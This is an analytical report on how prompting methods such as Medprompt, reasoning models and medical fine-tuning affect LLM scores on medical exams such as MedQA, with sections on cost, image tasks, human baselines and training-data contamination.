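A further experiment suggests that the wording of a prompt can still affect a reasoning model's score, mainly by changing how long the model works. One prompt told o1-preview that the user was in an emergency and needed an answer as fast as possible. Another told it to take as much time as it needed, and added that the user would be very sad if it rushed and got the answer wrong. Both prompts asked for only the answer. The second made the model produce far more hidden reasoning, and accuracy tended to rise as the reasoning got longer.

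Voting over shuffled options raised o1-preview's score on every dataset. Its built-in reasoning had evidently not removed all the errors that vary from run to run, which a vote can correct. The team did not need to test chain of thought separately, because o1-preview reasons whether or not the prompt asks it to, and OpenAI recommends against asking for it.

### The Japanese licensing exam

Japan held its national medical licensing exam in February 2024, after the last date covered by o1-preview's training data, so the model could not have been trained on these questions, as it might have been on MedQA's. Nori and colleagues removed questions with pictures or more than one correct answer and gave the models the remaining 275 in Japanese, each with five options.

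| Model and prompt | Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, five examples | 87.3% | 240 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt | 92.7% | 255 |
| GPT-4o, question only | 92.7% | 255 |
| o1-preview, question only | 98.2% | 270 |

Candidates usually need about 80% to pass. The real exam also fails anyone who chooses four or more "forbidden" options, but the team did not apply this rule.

Medprompt added 15 correct answers to GPT-4 Turbo's score with five examples. GPT-4o, released within the following year, reached the same total (92.7%) with no examples, and o1-preview answered 15 more questions correctly (98.2%). Chance would not usually produce a gap that large between the two models, even on a test this small. The gap was wider on the long questions, which describe a patient and call for more reasoning. Medprompt and voting still raised the scores of GPT-4o and o1-preview on this exam,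 but o1-preview had only five wrong answers left to correct.

Later models have done about as well on other years of the exam. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports combined scores on the 2019 and 2025 exams of 97.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96.3% for GPT-5, 96.1% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 95.6% for Grok-4. None of the four chose a forbidden option.

### What the extra accuracy cost

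Nori and colleagues also calculated the cost of running the whole MedQA test at October 2024 prices. The last two columns are calculated from their rounded figures.

| Model and prompt | MedQA score | Cost of 1,273 questions | Cost per question | Cost per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a few examples | About 88% | About $5 | 0.4 cents | |
| GPT-4o, Medprompt | About 92% | About $50 | 4 cents | $0.90 |
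| o1-preview, five votes | About 96% | About $500 | 39 cents | $9 |

Each step adds about 51 correct answers and multiplies the cost by ten. The most expensive option costs 39 cents a question, which is little for a doctor who needs help with one difficult case but adds up for a service that answers millions of questions.

The $500 covers five runs of o1-preview, or about $100 per run if all five cost the same. GPT-4 Turbo cost three to four times as much per token as GPT-4o, so running Medprompt on it would cost roughly $150 to $200 for the same amount of text. This fits the team's finding that o1-preview could be both cheaper and more accurate than the original Medprompt system, so a user still paying for that system in late 2024 would have done better to switch models.

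GPT-4o with Medprompt remained a reasonable choice for anyone who could accept 92%. It cost a tenth as much as the o1-preview vote.

### Open models

Researchers have also rebuilt Medprompt for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Maharjan and colleagues added its parts to Yi 34B one at a time. The table shows how many points each part added or took away:

| Part added | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MMLU medical subjects |
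|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five fixed random examples | +3.1 | +2.1 | +3.6 | +4.7 |
| Chain of thought | +5.1 | +1.2 | +11.2 | −2.1 |
| Nearest examples | +2.9 | +6.5 | +4.2 | +3.5 |
| Five shuffled votes | +3.1 | +2.6 | +4.9 | +2.9 |

Together, the parts raised Yi's MedQA score from 58.4% to 72.6%, above the 70.2% scored by Meditron 70B, an open model with medical training. Each part added more to Yi's score than it had to GPT-4 Turbo's.

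Chain of thought was the least dependable part. It gave Yi its largest gain on PubMedQA and its only loss, on the MMLU subjects. For the 8-billion-weight medical model that Bayarri-Planas and colleagues used in most of their tests, chain of thought without examples or voting raised the score by 1.8 points on MedQA but lowered it by 3.8 on MedMCQA and 2.5 on the Spanish exam. If a small model lacks the single fact that a short MedMCQA question depends on, writing out a paragraph of reasoning may just create more opportunities for error.

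Yi's examples also included reasoning written by GPT-4, a stronger model. The program allowed GPT-4 up to three attempts at each question before moving on to the next nearest one. Some of Yi's gain may therefore come from GPT-4's medical knowledge.

The Barcelona team tested models of different sizes using a larger version of the method, with five examples containing reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and 20 votes, each with the answer options shuffled. The table also includes GPT-4 Turbo for comparison and the models from the OpenMedLM study, which used five votes. The last column gives the share of the original errors that disappeared.

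| Model | Source | MedQA, question only | With the method | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bayarri-Planas and colleagues | 63.7% | 81.1% | 17.4 | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Bayarri-Planas and colleagues | 79.7% | 89.4% | 9.7 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayarri-Planas and colleagues | 61.6% | 74.2% | 12.6 | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Bayarri-Planas and colleagues | 77.9% | 85.3% | 7.5 | 34% |
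| Yi 34B | Maharjan and colleagues | 58.4% | 72.6% | 14.2 | 34% |
| Llama 2 70B | Maharjan and colleagues | 46.4% | 67.2% | 20.8 | 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nori and colleagues | 81.7% | 90.2% | 8.5 | 46% |

Bayarri-Planas and colleagues conclude that the method helps small models most, because retrieved examples make up for their limited knowledge. The small models did gain more percentage points, but they also had more errors to correct. The method cut errors by 48% in both Llama 3.1 models, although one is almost nine times the size of the other, and by about a third in both Qwen models. The proportion of errors corrected therefore varied more with model family than with size. Two pairs of models are a small sample, but the pattern gives little support to the idea that Medprompt mainly compensates for missing knowledge.

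The quality of the stored reasoning mattered more for the larger of two medically tuned models. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*, from the same centre, used explanations by Llama 3.1 70B and otherwise nearly the same settings as the study that used explanations by DeepSeek-R1. The 70-billion-weight model scored 86.9% on MedQA with Llama's explanations and 88.8% with R1's, while the 8-billion-weight model scored 80.6% and 80.9%. The larger model may be better at following R1's long explanations, although its gain of about 25 questions could partly be chance.

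### Reasoning models after o1-preview

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, like o1-preview. Bayarri-Planas and colleagues report that retrieval and 20 votes raised its MedQA score from 82.5% to 94.4%. This seems to contradict the results for o1-preview, because if examples hurt that model, they should not have helped R1 so much.

Most of this gain probably comes from a low starting score. *MedPRMBench* (2026) reports 89.8% for R1 on MedQA, and *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), which also tested translated versions, reports about 90% to 92% in most languages. Measured from those scores, the gain is only three to five points. The Barcelona team scored some answers by comparing the probabilities of the option letters, without having the model write anything. If R1's baseline came from that method, R1 had no chance to reason before answering.

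The remaining gain could come entirely from voting, because the team tested R1 only with retrieved examples and voting together. Running R1 with 20 votes and no examples would show whether the examples contribute. Until someone runs that test, R1's results are not good evidence that solved examples help reasoning models.

Baseline scores are uncertain for other models too. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) reports 88.2% for GPT-4o on MedQA, almost four points above the Microsoft team's zero-shot result. Medprompt's benefit for GPT-4o could be eight points or four, depending on which baseline is right.

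There is still a good case for using the whole method on models that don't reason by default. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) presents Medprompt's example retrieval as a current technique and recommends prompting particularly where fine-tuning isn't feasible. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) tested medical models with retrieved reasoning and with voting, and retrieval generally gave higher scores. Someone running a small model on a hospital's own computers has reason to use both retrieval and voting.

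With a reasoning model, voting over shuffled answer options is the only part of the prompting method with consistent support, and five votes cost about five times as much as one answer. Solved examples are risky unless a team has tested them on its own model. These models already write out their reasoning, and users can often choose how much. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* found that GPT-5.2 was slightly more likely to answer postgraduate medical questions correctly in its Thinking mode than in its faster Instant mode.

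MedQA leaves little room to measure further gains. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve reasoning models scored between 67.5% and 94.7%, and the margins of error of the top four overlapped. A model at 94.7% gets about 67 of the 1,273 questions wrong. If voting corrected 13 of them, the score would rise by one point, which is within the margin of error for a single score. MedPRMBench reports 92.1% for GPT-5.4 and 87.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, both below the 96.0% reported for o1-preview in 2024. The newer models are unlikely to have less medical knowledge, so differences in prompting and scoring between studies can evidently be larger than the gains Medprompt's parts would now produce.

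Harder questions would give prompting methods more room to improve scores. MedicalAgentsBench keeps only questions that fewer than half of its tested models answered correctly. GPT-4o scored 32.2% on the MedQA questions in that set. The score is low partly because the researchers chose questions that models had failed, so it is more useful for comparing methods than for judging how much medicine GPT-4o knows.

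Retrieval is more clearly worthwhile when it supplies facts instead of solved questions, because a reasoning model can work out its own method for answering an exam question but can't deduce what a particular guideline recommends. *Healthier LLMs* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about public health guidance and put passages from the guidance in the prompt. With these passages, several models matched or beat 92.5%, the best score without retrieval, which GPT-4.5 had achieved. Most did best with three to five passages, and finding the right passage produced the largest gains.

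## Whether the comparison isolates the value of medical training

GPT-4's win over Med-PaLM 2 shows that a model can reach the top MedQA score without a separate stage of medical training. It doesn't show how much that stage is worth, because the two systems differ in several other ways:

| | GPT-4 with Medprompt | Unified Med-PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-4, from OpenAI | PaLM 2, from Google |
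| Medical fine-tuning | None known | Five sets of medical questions |
| Examples in the prompt | Five, chosen for each question | A fixed set |
| Reasoning in the examples | Written by GPT-4 | Written by people |
| Calls per question | 5 | 44 |

A stronger base model could hide the benefit of medical training. Let G and P be the scores of GPT-4 and of PaLM 2 before its medical fine-tuning, both with a plain five-example prompt, and let M be the number of points that the fine-tuning added to PaLM 2. GPT-4's lead over Med-PaLM 2 with plain prompts is then:

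lead = G − (P + M)

In the published MedQA results, GPT-4 scored 83.9% and the medically fine-tuned PaLM 2 scored 79.7%, a lead of 4.2 points for GPT-4. These scores don't show how much the fine-tuning contributed. It could have added 2 points to a PaLM 2 score of 77.7%, or 15 points to a score of 64.7%, and GPT-4's lead would be the same. Google could have settled the question by testing PaLM 2 before the medical fine-tuning, but the main results from Singhal and colleagues don't include that score.

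### The lead before and after elaborate prompting

The scores do allow a rough estimate of how much of the lead came from prompting:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Unified Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, answer only | 83.9% | 79.7% | 4.2 |
| Medprompt or ensemble refinement | 90.2% | 85.4% | 4.8 |
| Gain from prompting, in points | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.6 |

On these figures, almost nine-tenths of the lead existed before either team used written reasoning, retrieval or voting. The other 0.6 points amount to about eight questions, which could easily be chance. Medprompt led the exam-only variant of Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5%, by 3.7 points. That lead can't be split the same way, because Singhal and colleagues give no plain-prompt score for the variant.

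The result depends heavily on the version of GPT-4. The 83.9% seems to come from GPT-4 Turbo, while the March release of GPT-4 led Med-PaLM 2 by only 1.7 points with random examples, or 2.6 points with the examples Google used.

The two prompting gains also measure different things, because the teams started from different examples and used different voting schemes. Neither team ran the other's method on its own model, so Medprompt might have raised Med-PaLM 2's score by either more or less than 5.7 points.

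Nori and colleagues came closer to using the same prompt for both models when they gave GPT-4 Google's reasoning examples. In a single run, GPT-4 scored about the same as Med-PaLM 2 did with chain-of-thought examples and a vote over 11 runs. Voting usually helps on MedQA, so Med-PaLM 2 would probably have scored lower in a single run. This supports the view that GPT-4 was ahead on MedQA for reasons other than Medprompt.

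The pattern is different on the other tests. The five-example scores in the table below are from the March GPT-4, because the Medprompt paper doesn't report plain-prompt scores from the newer model for most tests. A minus sign means Med-PaLM 2 was ahead.

| Test | GPT-4's lead with five examples | GPT-4's lead with elaborate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| MedMCQA | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| PubMedQA | −4.8 | 7.0 |
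| MMLU clinical knowledge | −1.9 | 7.1 |
| MMLU medical genetics | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| MMLU anatomy | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| MMLU professional medicine | −1.4 | 2.9 |
| MMLU college biology | −0.6 | 2.1 |
| MMLU college medicine | −4.6 | 5.8 |
| Average | −0.7 | 5.3 |

With plain prompts, Med-PaLM 2 was slightly ahead on average and led on five of the nine tests. GPT-4's later lead on most of the tests must have come from Medprompt, the newer version of GPT-4, or both. The last column somewhat exaggerates the change, because ensemble refinement lowered Med-PaLM 2's scores on PubMedQA and professional medicine. With its best prompts, Med-PaLM 2 scored almost the same as GPT-4 on those two. Even so, the claim that GPT-4 gained most of its lead before the elaborate prompts holds only for MedQA, and only if 83.9% is the right starting point.

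### Two uses of the same exam questions

Both teams used MedQA's training questions. Google used them to change Med-PaLM 2's weights, so every training question had some influence on every later answer, whereas Medprompt retrieves only five at a time. Nori and colleagues present retrieval as a way to use the training data without making billions of updates to the weights. Because both systems used medical data, the comparison is between two ways of using it.

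However, GPT-4 did well without the training questions. The newer version scored 81.7% with no examples. The unified Med-PaLM 2, which was trained on these questions and many more from MedMCQA, scored two points lower with five examples. The March version of GPT-4 scored 78.9%, slightly less than Med-PaLM 2.

Google's fine-tuning data included no PubMedQA questions, so this test helps show how much training on a test's own questions matters. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the lack of such training is why Med-PaLM 2 scored only 75.0% on PubMedQA with ensemble refinement. But the same model scored 79.2% with five plain examples, so the prompting method seems to have lowered the score more than the missing training data did. That higher score also beat the March GPT-4's by almost five points, which suggests that Med-PaLM 2's strengths went beyond the exams it had trained on. However, PaLM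 2 may have been good at reading abstracts before any medical training.

GPT-4 was almost certainly trained on a lot of medical text too. OpenAI has not disclosed its pretraining data, but a dataset large enough for GPT-4 would probably include medical papers, textbooks and health websites. Some open datasets that developers use to pretrain general models contain papers from PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. "No medical training" therefore means only that GPT-4 is not known to have had a separate stage of medical training. The practical question is whether such a stage adds anything to what a general model has already learned.

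### Medical models against their own base models

The most direct way to isolate the value of medical training is to compare a medical model with the general model it was made from. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, did this for seven medical language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The models' developers had started from general models such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral and trained them further on medical text, mostly PubMed papers. Each medical model had the same size and design as its base model.

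The team suspected that earlier studies had favoured medical models by writing one prompt that suited them and using it for both models. They gave each model its own prompt instead:

1. For each set of questions, they drew ten prompt formats and ten sets of three solved examples at random, and added a standard format.
2. They tried all 110 combinations on up to 500 development questions and kept the best one for that model. If a medical model came with a recommended format, they kept it and varied only the examples.
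3. They gave both models the test questions, each with its own best prompt.
4. They resampled the test questions 10,000 times to find a 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy. A medical model won or lost only if the interval excluded zero. Otherwise they counted a tie.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to ten medical models, questions about hospital notes, and fine-tuning. The table combines results from both papers.

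| Test | Medical model won | Tie | Medical model lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style questions, three examples | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Exam-style questions, only option letters allowed | 11.2% | 74.1% | 14.7% |
| Hospital notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Exam-style questions, after fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Hospital notes, after fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

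Medical training rarely helped on exam-style questions. The medically trained models lost often, partly because the scoring gave no credit for unclear or wrongly formatted answers. When the models could produce only an option letter, most of the losses became ties. Further training on papers may have made some models worse at following instructions without removing much medical knowledge.

The medical models did better after the team fine-tuned both models in each pair on the benchmark's training questions. They then won more than half the comparisons and lost none, but their average advantage was only 1.6 points. On questions about hospital notes, fine-tuning raised both kinds of model to high scores and left almost no difference between them. Notes contain abbreviations, fragments and errors that are uncommon in published papers, so training on papers may be poor preparation for them.

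The choice of prompt could reverse the result for an individual model. Clinical Camel, a medical version of Llama 2 70B, won none of its exam-style comparisons with that model when each had its own best prompt and three solved examples. It won 54.5% when both used Clinical Camel's best prompt. On one test, the two prompt formats differed mainly in the symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer", although the solved examples could differ too.

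Counting differences that could be due to chance further exaggerated the benefit of medical training. In the tests without examples, medical models won 9.4% of comparisons when prompts were chosen separately for each model and chance was taken into account. They appeared to win 70.5% when the prompt was chosen only for the medical model and every difference counted as a win or loss. Many earlier claims that medical models do better could have come from comparisons that used this second method.

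These results don't show that Google wasted its effort on Med-PaLM 2. Most of the models in the study had learned from research papers, whereas Google fine-tuned PaLM 2 on exam questions with answers. The study also left out free-text answers, and Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that medical models might do better on those.

### MedGemma and training on exam questions

Google's MedGemma is closer to Med-PaLM 2 because its training included medical exam questions. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google built it from Gemma 3, a general open-weight model, in versions with 4 and 27 billion weights.

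| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 50.7% | 64.4% | 74.9% | 87.7% |
| MedMCQA | 45.4% | 55.7% | 62.6% | 74.2% |
| PubMedQA | 68.4% | 73.4% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| MedXpertQA, text questions | 11.6% | 14.2% | 15.7% | 25.7% |

MedGemma's gains of about 13 points on MedQA are far larger than the 1.6 points that Jeong and colleagues found after fine-tuning. But Google's training set included questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, and nothing from MedXpertQA, a harder set of medical questions. MedGemma 4B gained only 2.6 points on MedXpertQA, so much of its improvement on MedQA may be specific to familiar kinds of question. MedGemma 27B gained 10 points on MedXpertQA, which is better evidence of a general improvement in medicine.

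The report labels the larger version's scores on the first three tests "with test-time scaling", which means extra computing when the model answers, but does not label Gemma 3's scores this way. The comparison at this size therefore mixes the effect of medical training with the effect of extra computing, much as the comparison between GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 did. In the 4-billion-weight comparison, neither model's scores have this label.

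Google also trained MedGemma with distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the answers of a larger one. A large model answered the medical questions and about 200,000 new ones it had written. MedGemma then learned from those answers and from the probabilities the large model gave to different words. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowledge the larger model already had. The gain is useful to anyone who needs a small model, but it doesn't show that the larger model would benefit from medical training.

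Google also ran MedGemma at a temperature of zero on medical tests but left other models at their defaults. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the team chose zero for that later version after informal tests on tuning data. Jeong and colleagues warn about this kind of one-sided tuning, though a temperature setting is unlikely to explain a 13-point gain.

### Images

Medical training has produced its largest gains on images. The table shows MedGemma's accuracy at naming or grading what is in an image, with no examples in the prompt.

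| Type of image | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue under a microscope | 37.1% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 69.8% |
| Retina | 14.4% | 20.3% | 27.7% | 64.9% |
| Skin | 52.5% | 66.9% | 81.0% | 71.8% |

MedGemma, a small medical model, easily beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model, on tissue and retina images. General models are pretrained on vast amounts of medical text but probably on few microscope slides with expert labels. MedGemma's training included about 32.6 million pairs of tissue images and text, and nearly 200,000 retina images. It included only about 53,000 skin images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on skin.

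The retina result may partly reflect familiarity with the grading system. Models had to assign one of five grades of diabetic eye disease, so random guessing would score 20%. Gemma 3 4B scored lower, perhaps because it didn't know how doctors apply the grades. MedGemma trained on images from the same collection as the test, so it could learn the grading system along with the signs of disease.

Chest X-rays provide a stricter test, because Google included two sets from other sources that it had not used for training. It scored the models with F1, which penalizes both missed conditions and false alarms. MedGemma 4B kept its advantage on both sets, scoring 48.1 and 50.1 compared with 32.6 and 32.0 for Gemma 3 4B. It also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on both.

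Jeong and colleagues tested LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo, two earlier medical image models trained largely on pictures and captions from medical publications. With three examples in the prompt, neither consistently beat its base model at answering questions about medical images.

*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models on radiology, pathology, skin and eye images, matching medical models with general ones from the same family. When neither type was trained further, the medical models had their clearest advantage on the kinds of image they had been trained for, though even there the advantage varied between tests and families.

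The team then adapted the general models to individual tasks. For diagnosis, they left each model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on the vectors it produced from the images. For questions about images, they trained a small number of added weights and the part that passes visual information to the language model. The adapted general models often matched or beat the medical models that had not been adapted. On unfamiliar kinds of image, they often did at least as well as medical models adapted in the same way.

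The result for familiar images is weaker evidence against medical training than it seems, because the general models had learned from labelled examples of the task and the medical models had not. A hospital that has such examples may do as well by adapting a general model as by downloading a medical one, while a hospital without them has more reason to choose a medical model trained on the right kind of images.

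### When medical training pays

The case against medical training is strongest for exam questions and large, recent base models. In the fine-tuning tests by Jeong and colleagues, medical models built on Llama 3 tended to win less often than those built on the older Llama 2. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a medical model whose scores on four sets of exam questions and clinical cases were within 0.26 points of those of Gemma 4 31B, the general model it was apparently built from. If a base model has already learned the material, further training on it adds little.

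Medical training hasn't been enough for some harder tasks either. In *CareMedEval dataset*, Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues (2025) gave general and biomedical models 534 French exam questions on judging the methods, statistics and weaknesses of research papers. No model got more than half of the questions completely right, although the models did considerably better when they wrote out their reasoning.

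The case for medical training is much stronger for conversations and long answers. On HealthBench Hard, a test of health conversations, KMed-31B scored higher than the other models in its report. Two other medical models, Shanzhi-M1 and Baichuan-M3, scored more than 20 points above Gemma 4 31B on that test, although they did much worse than Gemma on MedXpertQA. They have different base models, so training may not explain the whole difference, but their results show that exam scores can be a poor measure of how well a model handles health conversations.

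The first Med-PaLM had shown a similar split. Training on a few dozen answers by clinicians greatly improved its long answers, while a related method made no measurable difference on MedQA. That is too few answers to teach a model much medicine. They probably taught it which facts to include, how cautious to be and how to address a patient, and a good written prompt might have produced some of the same improvement.

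Medical training is also useful for small models. According to the MedGemma report, the most expensive model in its comparison had 500 times the computing cost of MedGemma 4B. A hospital can run a model that small on its own computers, without sending patient records to another company. It can also train the model on its own records, which are unlikely to be in any general model's training data. Google found that further fine-tuning halved MedGemma's errors in finding information in electronic health records. The results on hospital notes suggest that fine-tuning on the task matters more than whether the starting model was medical.

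Nori and colleagues write that fine-tuning "may offer synergistic benefits" when combined with prompting, and they recommend exploring both. The two can work together, since elaborate prompting added 5.7 points to the score of Med-PaLM 2, which Google had already fine-tuned.

It is less certain that a fine-tuned model outperforms a general one when both get the same prompts. When Bayarri-Planas and colleagues used their larger version of Medprompt on MedQA, their medically tuned models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters scored 0.2 and 0.6 points lower than general Llama 3.1 models of the same sizes. The retrieved exam questions may have given the general models much of what the medical models had learned in training.

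## What a score of 90 percent on MedQA measures

Researchers often compare MedQA scores with two human marks, 60% for a pass and 87% for an "expert". GPT-4's 90.2% is above both. The pass mark reflects the real exam's rules, but there is no sign that the 87% came from any expert answering MedQA questions.

### Where the 87% comes from

Liévin and colleagues list the figure in their results tables as "Human (expert score)", next to 90% for MedMCQA and 78% for PubMedQA. They do not describe running their own test of doctors on the questions.

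The 87% figure probably comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, the 2020 paper that introduced MMLU. In it, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues wrote that people at the 95th percentile get "around 87%" right on the US medical licensing exams, and they used this figure to estimate how well experts would do on MMLU. Liévin and colleagues list 87% for both MMLU's professional medicine questions and MedQA, which suggests that they reused the MMLU figure for MedQA.

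If so, 87% is what a very strong candidate would score on the real exam. Most candidates are medical students or new doctors, so calling them "experts" is misleading. An experienced specialist might well score lower, since the exam covers basic science and many specialties.

A candidate's 87% and GPT-4's 90.2% also come from different tests. MedQA's unofficial questions may be easier or harder than the real ones, and GPT-4's score is on the four-option version. In March 2023, GPT-4 made about a sixth fewer errors with four options than with five. If a candidate who scored 87% benefited equally, they would score about 89%, and GPT-4's lead would be about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. This estimate is rough, because real exam questions vary in their number of options and people may not benefit as much as GPT-4 did.

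Later papers have repeated the figure without these qualifications. *AgentClinic* (2024), which presents a simulated clinic for testing models, describes 90.2% as above human performance and credits the 87% to Liévin and colleagues. *From Small to Large* still used the 87% mark in 2026 to decide which models had reached expert level on MedQA. All six larger models in its main comparison reached it, as did two of the six smaller ones. The paper calls expert-level performance on MedQA a "firm claim", but that claim can be no more reliable than the 87% mark.

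GPT-4's score exceeded a nominal human level and was far above the pass mark, but how the model compares with practising doctors on these questions is unknown.

### Tests with real human scores

Some other medical tests do have measured human results. *MedXpertQA* (2025), a set of harder exam-style questions, calculates its human score from the answers of senior medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams. Most questions have at least 500 responses, and some have up to 238,000. These test-takers averaged 42.6% on the text questions.

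MedGemma 27B, which had scored 87.7% on MedQA, scored 25.7% on the same set. A model can pass the "expert" mark and still do much worse than trainees on difficult questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the people mostly answered the original questions, before the researchers reworked them and added wrong options. The researchers consider the effect on human accuracy minimal, but the difference in scores between the four-option and five-option versions of MedQA suggests that it may not be.

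Polish exams allow a more direct comparison, because the results of real candidates are available. *Polish-English medical knowledge transfer* (2024) reports that GPT-4o beat the average candidate on the spring 2024 exam for medical graduates. On the exams doctors take to qualify as specialists, even the best model scored below the median candidate in more than 30% of specialties. Some of those specialties had few candidates, and one had only nine. Still, the results are roughly what one would expect if models have broad textbook knowledge but are less reliable in narrow fields.

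Models have done better on questions about communication and ethics. *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills* describes a test with 40 questions from a commercial question bank whose users averaged 64%. GPT-4 scored 75%, GPT-4o 87.5% and o1, the finished version of o1-preview, 97.5%. With so few questions, chance could explain GPT-4's lead over the users but not o1's. The users were practising, though, and may have tried less hard than they would in an exam.

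### Whether GPT-4 had seen the questions

A high score means less if the model had already met the questions in its training data, a problem known as contamination. Nori and colleagues could not search GPT-4's training data, so they looked for signs of contamination in the model's output. In their March 2023 study, they introduced a test called MELD, short for "memorization effects Levenshtein detector":

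1. The team prompts GPT-4 to reproduce a known question.
2. A program compares the output with the original. It uses Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another.
3. If the two are almost identical, the team concludes that the question was probably in the training data and that GPT-4 had memorised it.

MELD detected clear signs that GPT-4 had memorised some of SQuAD 2.0, a widely used reading-comprehension dataset. The model reproduced the dataset's questions with 99% overlap 17% of the time. On the official USMLE practice material, the overlap never reached 50%.

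The contrast is some evidence that GPT-4 hadn't memorised the official questions as thoroughly as SQuAD, because about one in six should otherwise have come out almost word for word. But MELD can miss many questions that a model has seen. If all the SQuAD questions were in the training data, it failed to find a 99% match for 83% of them. The team describes the test as having high precision but "unknown recall". A match is good evidence that GPT-4 had seen a question, but the model may also have seen questions that produced no match.

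A model can also benefit from having seen a question that it cannot recite. Suppose GPT-4 had been trained on a student's forum post about a man with a wasted arm and a stiff leg, which explained why the answer was SOD1. It might then recognise the case in the exam without being able to reproduce any sentence of it, so MELD would not detect the earlier exposure.

The result is even less informative about MedQA, because it concerns official material behind a paywall. MedQA has been downloadable for years, so OpenAI probably had many more chances to collect its questions.

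GPT-4's scores are some evidence that leaked questions did not greatly raise its MedQA result. With five random examples in the prompt, the March version scored 81.4% on MedQA but 89.5% on the official self-assessment questions that did not refer to a picture. If leaks had greatly raised the MedQA score, the gap should have been smaller or reversed, unless MedQA is a much harder test. Nori and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that, in the benchmarks the company examined, GPT-4 did no better on contaminated questions than on clean ones. Later, o1-preview did very well on a Japanese exam held after its training data ended, so high scores are possible without leaked questions.

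### Searching the training text directly

Google could search its own model's training text for the test questions, which outsiders could not do for GPT-4. Singhal and colleagues found that 0.9% of the MedQA test questions, or about 12, shared a passage of at least 512 characters with that text. With a threshold of 120 characters, the share rose to 11.15%, or 142 questions.

A typical MedQA question is over 100 words long, so a match of 512 characters covers most of it and is very likely a copy. A match of 120 characters, or about 20 words, could be part of a copied question or a standard sentence about a patient's temperature, pulse and blood pressure. The real number of copied questions may lie between the figures for these two thresholds, or above both if the text includes translated or reworded questions, which a character search cannot find.

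Even at the higher figure, exact copies of test questions can't have raised Med-PaLM 2's score by more than about 1.7 percentage points. Its best result, 86.5%, means about 1,101 correct answers. If it got all 142 overlapping questions right, it would still have answered 959 of the other 1,131 correctly, which is 84.8%. GPT-4 had different training data, so this calculation doesn't apply to its 90.2%.

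### Guessing the question from its options

*From Small to Large* describes a newer memory test. The researchers showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the missing question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, then judged whether the written question matched the original. They ran the test on MedQA, a sample from MedMCQA and about 300 newer questions from the Medbullets website.

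The best models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, recovered 26.8% and 25.9% of the questions, and the weakest recovered 9.3%. The answer options often reveal the topic, so these results are less alarming than they sound. A medical student who saw HLA-B8, HLA-DR2, SOD1 and SMN1 could guess that the question was about an inherited disease affecting nerves or muscles. The judge also accepted questions that tested the same knowledge in different words, a much looser standard than MELD's.

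The models scored an average of 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct. If memorization caused the whole difference, it would add about two points to the overall score of a model that reconstructed a quarter of the questions. Some of the difference must have another cause, because easy questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct by guessing from their options. For every model, the largest group of questions was those it answered correctly but could not reconstruct.

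Every model also did worse on the Medbullets questions than on MedQA, by 5.5 to 16.2 points. Some MedQA questions came from the same website, but the Medbullets set contains questions posted since April 2022. These newer questions may be harder, as they prepare candidates for the later parts of the exam. Less exposure to them seems not to explain the drop for the best models, which reconstructed them slightly more often than the combined set.

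This evidence makes it unlikely that memorised questions account for most of the 90.2% score. Contamination could still have raised the score by a few points, and GPT-4 led Med-PaLM 2 by only 3.7 points.

### Questions without a good answer

Some MedQA questions are flawed. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024), Google's Med-Gemini team had physicians re-examine the test set. The physicians judged 7.4% of the questions unfit for testing because information was missing, the answer key was wrong or more than one answer was reasonable.

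That is about 94 questions, twice GPT-4's 47-question lead over Med-PaLM 2. A model that answered every sound question correctly and none of the faulty ones would score 92.6%. If it guessed at random on the faulty ones, it would average 94.5%, almost the same as the 94.7% that the two best models scored in *From Small to Large*, though they probably didn't reach it that way.

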